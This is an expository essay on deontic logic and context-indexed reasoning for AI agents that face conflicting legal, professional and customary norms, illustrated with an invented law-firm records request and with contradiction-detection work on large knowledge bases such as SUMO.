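# How AI agents should reason when norms from different contexts contradict each other

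## Norms, contexts and kinds of conflict

A norm is a rule that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted, possibly under conditions. Laws, professional codes, company policies and unwritten customs all contain norms. Most people, and the software that acts for them, are subject to several of these sets of norms at once, and the norms sometimes conflict. For example, an AI agent that answers document requests for an international law firm is subject to the law of each country involved, the rules of the legal profession and the etiquette of the people it writes to.

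The problem is older than language models. *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, by Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, uses norms to regulate independent software agents that share a system. The paper describes how an agent built to comply with its norms is paralysed when they conflict, because whatever it does or refrains from doing violates one of them.

### Obligation, consequence and context

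Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission. A statement follows from others, or is a logical consequence of them, if it is true in every possible situation where they are all true. For example, if a file is in the safe or on the desk, and it is not in the safe, it follows that it is on the desk. Logicians abbreviate statements with letters and symbols. If p stands for "the agent produces the record", then ¬p means "the agent does not produce the record", p ∧ q means "p and q", and p ∨ q means "p or q, or both".

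For any statement p, O p means "p is obligatory". The usual definitions, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), also use O to express prohibition and permission: p is forbidden when its denial is obligatory (O ¬p) and permitted when its denial is not obligatory (¬O ¬p). O p does not guarantee that p is true, since people break rules.

The same sentence can either create a norm or report one. "You may park here for one hour" creates a permission when someone with the authority to grant it says it, but only reports a permission when a passer-by does. On a widespread view, only the report can be true or false. An agent's database contains reports, so the agent can be mistaken about the norms even when the norms themselves agree.

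Such reports are usually true only in a particular context, meaning the setting whose rules and assumptions a statement relies on, such as a jurisdiction, a profession or a culture. A subscript can show the context, as in O_u p, which reads "p is obligatory in context u". *Indirect Normative Conflict* (da Silva, Braga and Zahn, 2015) ties every norm to an organisation or environment, and the norm is valid only there. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) instead uses "context" for the condition that activates a norm, for instance that the person asking about Karli's prescriptions is her husband. Such a condition is part of what the norm requires or allows and does not identify whose norm it is.

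### Three things that look like contradictions

If one log entry lists the record as sent and another lists it as not sent, the entries form a factual contradiction, p ∧ ¬p. They cannot both be true, so at least one is wrong.

The formula O p ∧ O ¬p, in which both p and its negation are obligatory, describes a normative conflict, a situation in which an agent cannot comply with all the norms that apply to it. In *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, Robaldo and Pozzato give the example of a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside. The fire makes it obligatory to leave and the sandstorm makes it obligatory not to. Both obligations can hold at the same time, and anyone in the building will violate one of them. Robaldo and Pozzato argue that a violation is not a contradiction.

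Another kind of conflict has the form O p ∧ ¬O p, in which p is both obligatory and not obligatory. Suppose one clerk reports that a court order is in force and another reports that it has lapsed. They contradict each other about a single norm, so one of them is mistaken, and the remedy is to check the order's status. Some apparent cases are not contradictions once the contexts are specified, because O_u p and ¬O_e p are both true if legal system u requires production and legal system e does not.

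The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that the contradictory of O p (p is obligatory) is ¬O p, not O ¬p. A conflict between O p and O ¬p is therefore not a contradiction by itself. It becomes one only if we add the principle that if p is obligatory, then ¬p is not. Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, includes this principle, so O p ∧ O ¬p implies both that ¬p is obligatory and that it is not. Goble (2009), in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'*, starts from the problem that conflicts seem commonplace, yet the standard system makes them logically impossible.

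The logician E. J. Lemmon thought that without the principle, deontic logic would be left with only truisms and paradoxes. The principle also seems right for a final verdict on what to do, since a verdict that both requires and forbids an action is useless. It is much less plausible for rules issued by separate authorities, because two legislatures can pass incompatible statutes.

Careful drafting does not remove the problem either. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. A criminal defence lawyer, for example, must keep a client's disclosures in confidence and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. These rules pass Marcus's test because both are easy to follow in a world where no client lies under oath, but they conflict once a client does lie. An agent's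 designers could likewise find a rulebook consistent by this test and still deploy the agent in situations where it cannot follow every rule.

### Direct, indirect and intersecting conflicts

The legal philosopher Alf Ross sorted conflicts in 1958 by how far two norms overlap, and Olson and colleagues restate his classes in a form that a program can check. They compare the actions in two norms that have inconsistent verdicts and can apply at the same time. In a direct conflict, the actions are the same, as when an agent is told both to share someone's medical records and not to share them. In an indirect conflict, one action is a special case of the other. For example, Karli first tells the agent that it must share her health conditions with her children, and later that it must not share her medical records. Telling the children about a health condition is one way of sharing medical records.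 In an intersecting conflict, the actions overlap but neither contains the other, as when Karli allows the agent to share her records but forbids it to upset her husband. Some disclosures would upset him and others would not, and the agent could also upset him without sharing any records.

Intersecting conflicts are easy to miss because two norms can seem compatible until a case falls under both. Kollingbaum and colleagues describe a norm that forbids everyone from sharing any information with a particular agent, and a newer norm that requires everyone to share a particular item with all agents. The norms conflict only over sharing that item with that agent, and both still apply in other cases.

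Da Silva and colleagues use "indirect" more broadly, for any conflict that appears only after someone adds facts about how the people, actions and settings relate. In their example, one norm obliges attendees to be silent during talks and another allows students to ask questions in class. The conflict becomes visible only when one knows that a student is an attendee, that a class is a talk and that nobody can ask a question silently. Conflicts that are indirect in this sense can fall into more than one of Ross's classes, and a program cannot detect them from the text of the norms alone.

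If one norm forbids leaving the building and another permits it, a person who stays inside violates neither. Robaldo and Pozzato follow the jurist Hans Kelsen in counting this as a conflict, though later writers call it "unilateral" because only acting on the permission leads to a violation. "Paralysis" poorly describes these cases, since a cautious agent can always comply by not using the permission, although it then loses a freedom that somebody meant it to have.

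### Whether anyone has a rule for settling the conflict

Conflicts between jurisdictions often come with a recognised rule for settling them. When a lawyer licensed in one US state appears before a court in another state with different ethical rules, the rules of the place where the court sits apply under Rule 8.5(b) of the American Bar Association's model rules, as Bloomberg Law's *ABA Guidance Doesn't Fully Clarify Ethics and Interstate Practice* summarises it. For conduct outside a pending case, the model rule applies the rules of the place where the conduct occurred, unless its "predominant effect" is elsewhere. The Massachusetts version, in *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 8.5*, instead applies the rules of the place where the lawyer has their principal office, with a similar exception. Because each settling rule belongs to a jurisdiction, a Boston lawyer who gives advice while visiting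 a state that follows the model text could find that the two states' settling rules give different answers.

Professional codes settle some conflicts between norms. The ABA's *Formal Opinion 473* (2016) discusses a rule under which a lawyer may reveal client information to the extent the lawyer reasonably believes necessary to comply with a court order. This permission lifts the duty of confidentiality, while the obligation to disclose comes from the court. But a code binds only the members of its profession, so when an accountant and a lawyer work on the same file under different duties, neither code has authority over the other.

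When customs conflict, there is usually no tribunal or committee with authority over both. Suppose an agent arranges a first meeting between two companies, and one side's custom obliges visitors to bring a gift while the other's treats a gift as an attempt to buy favour. The agent can ask, guess or follow the host's custom, but nobody has authorised any of these choices in advance.

Some conflicts are easy to resolve even without an official rule. Goble (2013), in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, distinguishes resolvable conflicts, in which one obligation outweighs the rest, from irresolvable ones. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and comes upon a serious accident clearly ought to help the victims. A conflict can be irresolvable because the obligations have equal weight, as when someone can save either of two twins but not both. It can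 also be irresolvable because the obligations are too unlike to compare, which may be true for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Conflicts between customs can also involve obligations that are too unlike to compare, and a finer scale of importance would not help to settle them.

### The records case

In an invented example that combines several of these features, an agent at a law firm holds a client's record and receives a request for it. Norms from three contexts apply to three actions: producing the record (p), redacting the personal data in it (r) and keeping an audit log of what happened to it (l).

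- A court order (u) requires the agent to produce the record, unredacted, and to keep the log: O_u p, O_u ¬r, O_u l.
- A data protection rule (e) requires it either not to produce the record or to redact it, and to keep the log: O_e (¬p ∨ r), O_e l.
- A lawyer's duty of confidentiality (b) requires it not to produce the record, and to keep the log: O_b ¬p, O_b l.

Leaving the log aside, the agent has four options.

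| What the agent does | Court order (u) | Data protection rule (e) | Confidentiality duty (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the record unredacted | complies | violates | violates |
| Produces it redacted | violates | complies | violates |
| Withholds it, unredacted | violates | complies | complies |
| Withholds it, redacted | violates | complies | complies |

Every row contains at least one violation. The court order requires the agent to disclose the record unredacted, but the confidentiality duty forbids disclosing it at all and the data protection rule forbids disclosing it without redaction. The duty and the rule are compatible, since an agent that withholds the record satisfies both. Sending a redacted copy as a compromise would breach both the court order and the confidentiality duty. All three contexts require the log, and the agent can keep it whichever row it chooses.

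The clash between the court order and the data protection rule can be written as three separate norms: produce the record, do not redact it, and do not produce it without redacting it. An agent can comply with any two of these but not all three. Olson and colleagues and da Silva and colleagues both define conflict as a relation between two norms, so software that checks for conflicts using either definition would find this clash only if somebody had first combined the court's two demands into one norm, "produce the record unredacted".

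Real law offers more ways to resolve the conflict than the records case does. The ABA opinion would let the lawyer comply with the order, while advising the lawyer to seek a protective order that lets only the court and people who need to know see the information. Cross-border disputes over records also have their own case law. The records case omits these options so that the conflict remains and readers can see how a given method of reasoning handles it.

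### Four requirements

Goble judges logics by fixed criteria, which is good practice because almost any method looks sensible on an example its author chose. Four requirements seem the minimum for an agent that has to act.

1. No arbitrary obligation follows. In standard deontic logic O p and O ¬p together imply O q for any q whatever, a result with the name "deontic explosion" and a short proof. An agent that reasoned this way would pass from a dispute over one record to an obligation to delete the firm's archive, and to another obligation to preserve it. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) count a deontic logic as conflict-tolerant only if it blocks this inference.

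2. Undisputed norms keep their force. The obvious cure for explosion is a weaker logic, and weaker logics lose good conclusions along with bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example. Someone is obliged both to meet Jones and not to meet Jones. The same person ought to visit Tom and ought, if visiting Tom, to hand over a letter. Jones has nothing to do with it, yet in three main families of conflict-tolerant logic it no longer follows that the person ought to hand over the letter. In the records case the corresponding failure would be an agent that stops keeping the log because the court and the bar disagree about something else.

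3. The agent gets a decision or is told that none is determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas names two ways in which a theory can fail to guide action: it can recommend incompatible actions, or recommend none. Labelling each obligation with its source does not cure either. Goble discusses a man, Smith, whose country requires him to fight or perform alternative service, and whose conscience forbids him to fight. He ought to perform alternative service, but neither source requires that by itself, so he needs some common "ought" that draws on both. Where the norms really do leave the matter open, the agent has to know that they do. Otherwise it may pick an option at random and present the pick as a conclusion, when it could have asked a person with the authority to choose.

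4. The norm not followed stays on record. Robaldo and Pozzato complain that almost all conflict-tolerant logics treat a conflict as one more consistent formula, indistinguishable from the rest, so that software has nothing to report to the legislators who could amend the law. They also raise the matter of punishment: perhaps nobody should sanction an agent that could not have complied, but to judge that, someone has to be able to see which norms applied. If the agent in the records case withholds the record, the firm is still in breach of a court order. It has to explain itself to the court, and if the client later consents to disclosure, the order is still waiting.

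## How one contradiction can make everything obligatory

In classical logic, which most automated theorem provers use, every statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this explosion, and its proof takes four lines. Suppose that, according to one log entry, the agent produced a record (p) and, according to another, it did not (¬p). Let q be any unrelated statement, such as "the client is a minor".

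1. p, from the first entry.
2. ¬p, from the second entry.
3. p ∨ q, from line 1, because "p or q" is true whenever p is true.
4. q, from lines 2 and 3, because at least one of p and q is true and p is not.

The proof is named after the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who published it, although medieval logicians already knew versions of it. It works whatever q means, so the same four lines also prove that the client is not a minor. A program that reasoned this way from the two entries could prove any answer to any question.

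The four lines do not apply directly to the conflict O p ∧ O ¬p, because it is not itself a contradiction. Deriving an explosion from the conflict requires further assumptions about obligation.

### From one conflict to every obligation

Standard deontic logic rules out conflicts with the principle that if O p then ¬O ¬p, usually called axiom D. In the records case, the court order gives O p, so ¬O ¬p follows by axiom D. This contradicts the confidentiality duty, which gives O ¬p. By the four-line proof, any statement then follows, including obligations such as "the agent ought to delete the log" and factual claims such as "the client is a minor".

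Robaldo and Pozzato point out that deleting D, which seems the obvious repair, does not stop the standard system from producing deontic explosion. Two of the remaining rules are responsible, though both look harmless. The combination rule leads from O p and O q to O (p ∧ q), so an agent that ought to call the client and ought to file a form ought to do both. The closure rule leads from O p to O q when q follows from p, so an agent that ought to send a signed copy ought to send a copy. Let d stand for "the agent deletes the log".

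1. O p, from the court order.
2. O ¬p, from the confidentiality duty.
3. O (p ∧ ¬p), by combination.
4. O d, by closure, because d follows from p ∧ ¬p.

Nothing follows about the client's age in this version, but every action becomes obligatory, including deleting the log that all three contexts require the agent to keep.

The proof omits the subscripts that show where each obligation comes from. With subscripts, the obligations would be O_u p and O_b ¬p, and line 3 could not combine them because they are of different kinds. But an agent that has to act needs some overall "ought" that draws on all its sources, and the proof applies to that overall "ought".

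Removing the confidentiality duty would not help either, because the court order and the data protection rule still supply O p, O ¬r and O (¬p ∨ r). Combining them gives an impossible requirement, from which closure again yields O d.

In some systems, violating a single norm can cause this explosion even if no other norm conflicts with it. *Contrary-to-duty* obligations arise when someone violates another obligation, such as a duty to apologise for a missed appointment. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) proves a result called conditional explosion from four axioms about such obligations. If A is obligatory in certain circumstances, then once A is violated in those circumstances, anything compatible with the violation is obligatory. If the agent withholds the record in breach of the court order, for example, deleting the log becomes obligatory because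 it is compatible with withholding the record.

### What it costs to give up the combination rule

Without the combination rule, the proof stops at line 2. The agent is still obligated to do whatever follows from producing the record and whatever follows from not producing it, but deleting the log follows from neither.

*Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* gives a legal example of conflicting obligations. A shipping company planned to use two vessels for two contracts, but one vessel sank and the company could not perform both contracts with the other. The court still found it in breach of the contract it had abandoned and ordered it to pay damages. Governatori and Mullins conclude that both obligations held, even though the company could not fulfil both.

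The best-known objection to dropping the combination rule is the army-service argument, which comes from the philosopher John Horty. Smith must fight or serve, O (f ∨ s), and must not fight, O ¬f. The standard way to derive that he ought to serve, O s, is to combine the premises into O ((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f) and then apply closure. Without the combination rule, an agent cannot take the first step, even though Smith's two obligations do not conflict.

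The records case involves the same kind of inference. Suppose the court had asked for the record without insisting on an unredacted copy, and no confidentiality duty applied. The court would require the agent to produce the record, and the data protection rule would require the agent to withhold or redact it, so the sensible conclusion would be to redact it. An agent could not reach that conclusion without the combination rule.

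A defender can answer that this hardly matters, since anyone who obeys both premises will serve, or redact, anyway. *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* recounts Horty's reply that other norms may depend on the conclusion. Perhaps anyone who ought to perform alternative service ought to enrol in a training programme. If O s can't be derived, the duty to enrol can't be either. This reply seems right for software, where one rule often triggers another. For example, a firm might require a second person to check every record that the agent ought to redact.

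If a single norm requires something impossible, closure alone makes everything obligatory. Goble's logic P, which keeps closure and drops combination, therefore assumes that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. That assumption is awkward for an agent that takes instructions from people, because people sometimes give impossible orders.

Allowing combination only for obligations that an agent can fulfil together does not solve the problem, as Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte explain in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*. In the records case, closure leads from O ¬p to O (¬p ∨ d), since "withhold the record or delete the log" follows from "withhold the record". The agent can satisfy this together with O p by producing the record and deleting the log. The restricted rule therefore allows O (p ∧ (¬p ∨ d)), and closure then gives O d. Every possible action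 becomes obligatory in this way, which is little better than making every action obligatory. If the rule instead requires that the combined action be permitted, everything permitted becomes obligatory.

Meheus and colleagues also report Goble's general version of this argument. If a rule decides whether to combine two obligations by testing only those two, one conflict will make everything that passes the test obligatory. Their own logic takes the whole set of obligations into account. A reasoner using it assumes that each obligation is safe to combine until it finds a conflict involving that obligation, then withdraws the conclusions that relied on it. They add that there would be no real problem to solve if the reasoner knew in advance which obligations it could safely combine.

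### What it costs to give up closure

An agent that drops closure and keeps combination still derives O(p ∧ ¬p), an obligation to do the impossible, but can derive nothing further from it. It can also derive very little from sensible obligations. In one of Goble's examples, Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song, but without closure it does not follow that Jones ought to tell a joke. The army-service argument also fails, because its last step uses closure.

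Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether legal obligations obey closure. Goble imagines a law against camping on public streets at any time, and a camper who pleads that it never mentioned Thursday night. The plea would clearly fail, which suggests that the law does forbid camping on Thursday. The philosopher John Broome replies that the camper has broken the law against camping at any time, so no separate law about Thursdays is needed. Governatori and Mullins support Broome with a variation in which a second norm permits camping on Tuesdays. Strict closure would derive a Tuesday ban from the general one, despite the express permission. They suggest that legal systems treat closure as a defeasible rule, one whose conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule or an exception defeats it. The general ban then covers Thursday but not Tuesday.

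Defeasible closure alone would not stop a contradiction from making unrelated acts obligatory. If an agent had already derived O (p ∧ ¬p), the norms requiring the log could defeat O d, but no norm mentions repainting the office, so nothing would defeat an obligation to do it. The logics that Governatori and Mullins consider stop the problem earlier. When two directly opposed rules apply and neither is stronger, a cautious reasoner derives neither obligation, so it cannot combine them into O (p ∧ ¬p).

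Goble's own compromise was to restrict closure to obligations that don't conflict. In one version of the rule, if q follows from p and p is permitted (¬O ¬p), then O p implies O q. The logic also counts every logical truth as obligatory, including ¬(p ∧ ¬p), so p ∧ ¬p is never permitted and the step from O(p ∧ ¬p) to O d fails. Under this rule, Jones ought to tell a joke as long as nothing forbids telling it and singing the song together. Smith ought to serve, given the extra premise that he may refuse to fight and serve instead.

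The restriction works badly when one norm contains both a disputed demand and an undisputed one. Suppose the court order is a single norm, "produce the record and keep the log", and the confidentiality duty is another, "do not produce the record, and notify the client". Only the demands about the record are in dispute. To infer that it ought to keep the log, the agent needs the premise that it may produce the record and keep the log. To infer that it ought to notify the client, it needs the premise that it may withhold the record and notify the client. Because the two norms conflict, these premises cannot both be true in Goble's system, so the agent loses at least one undisputed duty. This violates the requirement that undisputed norms keep their force, and it makes the outcome depend on how someone divided the rules into sentences. Goble later wrote that he had become less optimistic about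 these logics and that the restriction had little to recommend it except its success.

In the same chapter, Goble tried limiting how a reasoner may change the content of an obligation. The reasoner may reorder "p and q" or drop q, but it may not go from O p to O (p ∨ d), because d is new content. Every elementary statement in a derived obligation must already appear in the obligations it came from, so nothing about the log can follow from two norms about producing a record. This system passes all the tests in the chapter, including the army-service argument, but Goble had no account of what its formulas mean in terms of possible situations, and he thought the system seemed ad hoc without further philosophical work.

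### What it costs to give up classical logic

Paraconsistent logics allow a contradiction without allowing everything to follow from it. Many of them reject line 4 of the original proof, the step from "p or q" and "not p" to q. But the army-service argument uses the same step to get from "fight or serve" and "do not fight" to "serve", so a logic that simply discards it will make that argument hard to justify as well.

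Peterson (2020) argues in *How to Act?* that a logic for artificial agents has to avoid deontic explosion, because conflicts do occur and an agent that reasoned explosively could justify doing anything. Peterson traces the problem to a rule governing "or" and builds a logic without it. Conflicting obligations then no longer make everything obligatory, but the logic does not determine which one the agent should follow. Someone outside the system has to set the priority. Peterson gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose itinerary requires it to go straight, while the traffic light is red and a police officer is directing it to turn right. A pedestrian whom the officer has not seen then steps into its path. The vehicle should stop, but that conclusion depends on a judgement about what matters most.

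### Contradictions in large knowledge bases

The most detailed evidence on how often explosion misleads a working system comes from collections of facts and definitions, not norms. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, or SUMO, is a hand-written set of about 80,000 logical statements covering some 20,000 everyday and technical concepts. Programs use it to answer questions by formal proof. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (2017), Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues tested a version of its 2010 release containing 55,588 formulae. SUMO's developers had believed it consistent until a competition between theorem provers exposed contradictions. They had corrected those and others found later.

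The whole collection was too large to check at once, so Schulz and colleagues tested subsets of it. To build each subset, they picked a symbol, such as the name of a relation, and selected one or more formulae that contained it. A filter then added the formulae that seemed to define the other symbols in those, and repeated this for each new symbol up to a limit. A theorem prover searched each subset for up to three seconds for a contradiction, which would also be a contradiction in the whole collection. They tested 16,200 subsets for each of three groups of 600 symbols, one chosen at random, one from among the rarest and one from among the most common.

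| Starting symbols | Subsets proved consistent | Subsets proved contradictory | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,577 | 19 | 14,604 |
| Rarest | 965 | 11 | 15,224 |
| Most common | 4,024 | 623 | 11,553 |

The 653 contradictory subsets contained 67 distinct cores, the small groups of axioms that the prover used to reach a contradiction. All 67 included the same axiom, which was supposed to define the union of two classes, but its author had written "instance" where the definition needed "member". After the team removed it, they found no more contradictions. This does not prove that the remaining axioms are consistent, because about 85 per cent of the subsets had produced no answer either way.

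The same method found two inconsistencies in a fragment of OpenCyc, the public version of the Cyc commonsense knowledge base. One involved seven axioms, two of which confused types of temporal things with types of geographical region. The other involved twenty axioms, and its cause was less clear.

Pease and Schulz, in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, describe a later and larger check. They translated all of SUMO into a form that provers could use, which gave 2,094,675 formulae, and generated 45,387 test sets from these. Running a prover on the test sets took more than a day and found a contradiction with a 120-step proof. An axiom about weather said that anything located in an air stream is a gas. Together with other axioms, this implied that the United Nations, which SUMO classifies as a collection, could be in an air stream and so be a gas, although a collection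 cannot be a gas. The axiom should have said "part of" instead of "located in", since a bird can be in an air stream without being a gas. Brown, Pease and Urban (2023), in *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory*, have since extended the search to some statements that earlier translations could not fully express, such as general claims about relations.

SUMO remained useful throughout, even though in principle its contradictions implied everything. A prover with limited time does not derive everything that follows from its axioms. It usually starts with the axioms that seem relevant to a question, adds the denial of the proposed answer and looks for a contradiction. It will miss a contradiction among the axioms themselves if the faulty ones were not selected or the derivation is too long. A program can also check whether a finished proof used the denial of the answer. If the proof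 did not use it, the contradiction came from the axioms alone and the proof does not support the answer. Schulz and colleagues recommend this check because no available tool can guarantee that a knowledge base of this size is consistent.

This protection gets weaker as reasoning software improves. Pease and Schulz report that they typically find a few contradictions a year in SUMO, through chains of reasoning so deep that earlier provers had not reached them. A more capable agent could find the same chains while answering an ordinary question.

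A long period without trouble also doesn't mean that few errors remain. Schulz and colleagues showed this by damaging Mizar, a library of formal mathematics in which they had found no contradictions. They deleted a necessary assumption from more than 6,000 statements, then repeatedly searched 3,600 subsets of the library with a theorem prover and repaired each faulty statement it exposed. After seven rounds the prover found nothing further, yet 3,590 of the subsets still contained at least one damaged statement. A different prover, given the same time limit, then exposed more of them.

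Testing the rules before deployment can also miss problems that appear only with the facts of a case. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) checked a small part of a SUMO translation they knew to be inaccurate, and it passed. The provers revealed the inaccuracy only after the researchers added reasonable facts about particular individuals. They recommend including such facts in the tests. For a legal agent, that would mean testing the rulebook together with sample cases.

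Conflicting norms are probably harder to avoid by luck than SUMO's errors were. The court order and the confidentiality duty both concern producing the record, so a relevance filter is likely to select both when someone asks whether to produce it. The check on finished proofs would not help with the second kind of deontic explosion. Without axiom D, O p and O ¬p are consistent, so a search for contradictions among the norms finds nothing. The proof that the agent ought to delete the log uses the denial of that conclusion, as a sound proof would, so it passes the check.

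## Indexing each norm to its context

The subscripts in O_u p and O_b ¬p block deontic explosion by keeping the court order separate from the confidentiality duty. John McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) uses a more general notation that attaches any statement to a context, whether or not it is a norm. In this notation, ist(c, p) means "the proposition p is true in the context c".

The first examples concern two men called Holmes. Holmes is a detective with no wives in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and a Supreme Court justice who had one wife in the context of US legal history. A term can also have a value in one context and none in another. The justice's mother had the maiden name Jackson, but the detective's mother has no maiden name because the stories never give one.

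### Contexts as objects

In ist(c, p), c names an object, much as "Boston" does, so a program can make statements about the context itself. It can store when a data protection rule came into force, or that the rule binds this law firm. It can also state general rules, such as that the agent should keep a log whenever any context that binds the firm requires one.

McCarthy (1996), in *A Logical AI Approach to Context*, does not define a context. He compares asking what a context is to asking what an element of a mathematical group is, where only the relations among the elements matter. Two contexts in which exactly the same sentences are true can still be different contexts, because they may relate differently to others. This view suits law well, because two countries could enact the same statute word for word, and a ruling by one country's highest court would still bind only that country's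 judges.

One can always remove the contexts by writing their assumptions into longer sentences. But the program then has nothing that represents the old theory as a whole, so it cannot state that theory's limits or reason from outside it. An agent whose rules had been rewritten this way could still apply the court order, but it would have trouble representing the possibility that the whole order had lapsed.

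Every ist statement belongs to some outer context, which McCarthy calls c0. In the records case, c0 would hold the agent's own information about which norms exist:

- c0: ist(u, O p)
- c0: ist(b, O ¬p)

To use the court order, the agent enters context u, where it can write O p without the ist wrapper and reason as usual. When it leaves, it has to wrap each conclusion, so q becomes ist(u, q). It can then enter b and do the same with O ¬p. O p and O ¬p never appear unwrapped in the same context, so no rule can combine them.

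McCarthy also holds that there is no outermost context, since someone can always question the assumptions of whichever context the program is using. For norms, this means c0 is one more set of assumptions that the firm or the agent's developers wrote, not a neutral standard for settling conflicts between them.

### The propositional logic of context

McCarthy cared more about useful derivations than about any particular logic for them. Buvac and Mason (1993) supplied such a logic in *Propositional Logic of Context*. They treat ist as a modality, which is an operator that applies to a whole sentence, as "necessarily" does. They also give each context its own vocabulary. In the list below, φ and ψ are any sentences, the arrow means "if ... then", and "c: φ" means that φ is provable in context c.

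1. c: φ, if φ is a logical truth in c's vocabulary, such as "the record is sealed or it is not".
2. c: ist(d, φ → ψ) → (ist(d, φ) → ist(d, ψ)). Whatever follows from the truths of a context is also true in it.
3. c: ist(d, ist(e, φ) ∨ ψ) → (ist(d, ist(e, φ)) ∨ ist(d, ψ)). If d contains "φ is true in e, or ψ", then d also contains one of the two alternatives by itself.
4. From c: φ and c: φ → ψ, infer c: ψ.
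5. From c0: ist(c, φ), infer c: φ, and the other way round. These are the steps of entering and leaving.

Buvac and Mason proved the system sound and complete, meaning that it proves exactly the formulas that hold in all its models. A model gives each context a set of truth assignments, each describing one way things might be according to that context, and ist(c, p) holds when p is true in all of c's assignments. The two norms are consistent because a model can give u a single assignment in which "O p" is true and "O ¬p" is false, and give b a single assignment with the values swapped. Both ist formulas then hold. Each context in this model also obeys axiom D, which rules out conflicts within a context.

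The second axiom also shows the limit of this protection. If a context contains a contradiction, it also contains every sentence in its vocabulary, because all of them follow classically from the contradiction. Indexing keeps this explosion from spreading to other contexts, but it does not protect the context that contains the contradiction.

The third axiom is a strong assumption for legal work because it requires every context to specify what is true in the others. Suppose a lawyer's file shows that either the court has ordered production or the client has waived confidentiality, but not which. Under the axiom, a context cannot contain this disjunction and leave open which part is true. An agent that often works from incomplete files would need a weaker system.

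### Silence and denial

The formula ist(c, ¬p) means that p is false in context c, whereas ¬ist(c, p) means only that p is not established there. Hayes (2007), in *Context Mereology*, points out that a proposition may have no truth value in a context, in which case ist(c, p) and ist(c, ¬p) are both false.

Hayes defines a weaker kind of truth in a context, where p is weakly true in c if ist(c, ¬p) does not hold. For example, after a day's drive through seven American states, "I was in Texas" and "I was in Mississippi" are both weakly true of that day, because each was true at some time during it. "I was in Texas and in Mississippi" is not, because it was never true at any one time. ist expresses strong truth, which requires a statement to be true throughout the context. Hayes proves that, under six axioms, one can treat any context as a set of points at which every proposition is either true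 or false. A proposition is then strongly true if it is true at all the points and weakly true if it is true at some of them.

Hayes expects readers to dispute the axiom that no contradiction is true throughout a context. People's beliefs and documents do contain contradictions. But Hayes finds it hard to see what classical logic could do with a context that contained one, beyond recording it.

The two negations distinguish between a rule that releases an agent from a duty and a rule that never mentions the duty. Let n stand for "the agent notifies the client". The court order does not mention notification, so ¬ist(u, O n) is true. Inferring ist(u, ¬O n) would be a mistake, because that formula says the court decided that the agent need not notify the client. Some bodies of rules include the principle that whatever they do not require is optional. Somebody has to add that principle to the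 relevant context explicitly, because it does not follow from the logic.

### Contexts with their own models

Ghidini and Giunchiglia (2002), in *What is Local Models Semantics?*, start from separate languages rather than dividing up one, and ask which combinations of local views fit together. They explain the idea with a glass box divided into six sectors, two rows of three, containing exactly two balls. Mr Blue looks at it from the short side and Mr Pink from the long side. Neither can judge depth, so Blue can see a ball on the left, on the right or both, while Pink can see one or two balls, each on the left, in the centre or on the right. The phrase "in the centre" is therefore meaningful only to Pink.

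A local model is one complete state of a single view. Blue has three local models and Pink has six, which gives eighteen pairs, but some are impossible because both are looking at the same box. If Blue sees only one ball, the other must be behind it, so Pink must see two. Likewise, if Pink sees only one ball, Blue must see two. These compatibility constraints leave twelve pairs.

Reasoning across contexts means eliminating pairs of views, one from each context. Suppose Blue sees a ball on the left and none on the right, and Pink sees none in the centre. Blue's report leaves three pairs, in which Pink sees balls at left and centre, left and right, or centre and right. Pink's report rules out the two with a ball in the centre, so Pink must see balls on the left and right. This inference doesn't require either man's language to contain the other's words.

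Local models can also represent ignorance. If a wall hides two of Pink's three positions, the context describing Pink's view contains several local models, and "there is a ball in the centre" is true in some and false in others. Even two complete views may not determine what the box contains. Two balls can be placed in six sectors in fifteen ways, but these produce only twelve distinct pairs of views. When both men see two balls, for example, the balls could lie on either of two diagonals.

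Gratton's *A Strongly-Local Contextual Logic* distinguishes the two families by where they state their connecting rules. Logics of context partition one knowledge base and relate its parts with rules in the same language. Multi-context systems, which include Giunchiglia's work, keep separate logical systems and relate them with rules stated outside all of them. An agent that may have to question a connecting rule has some reason to prefer a logic of context, where the rule is a sentence like any other. Separate systems seem the better fit when two bodies of law don't share concepts, because nobody has to design a common vocabulary first.

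### An indexed statement or an indexed operator

O_u p is shorter than ist(u, O p) and is enough for many purposes. The subscript attaches only to the obligation, while the action p and all the ordinary facts stay in one common language. A single formula, O_u p ∧ ¬p, can therefore state that the agent broke the court's rule. With ist, the obligation is inside u and the fact that the agent withheld the record is outside it, so someone has to ensure that "produce the record" means the same in both places.

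The longer notation is useful when that guarantee fails. A court, for example, might count handing over a summary as producing the record, while a privacy regulator might not. With ist, the agent can store each definition in its own context. A subscript on O cannot express the difference, because the court and the regulator disagree about what counts as p, not about whether p is obligatory.

The ist notation also gives two ways to deny an obligation. The formula ist(u, ¬O p) means that under the order production is not required, and ¬ist(u, O p) means that the order does not establish that production is required. In the subscript notation, both are written ¬O_u p.

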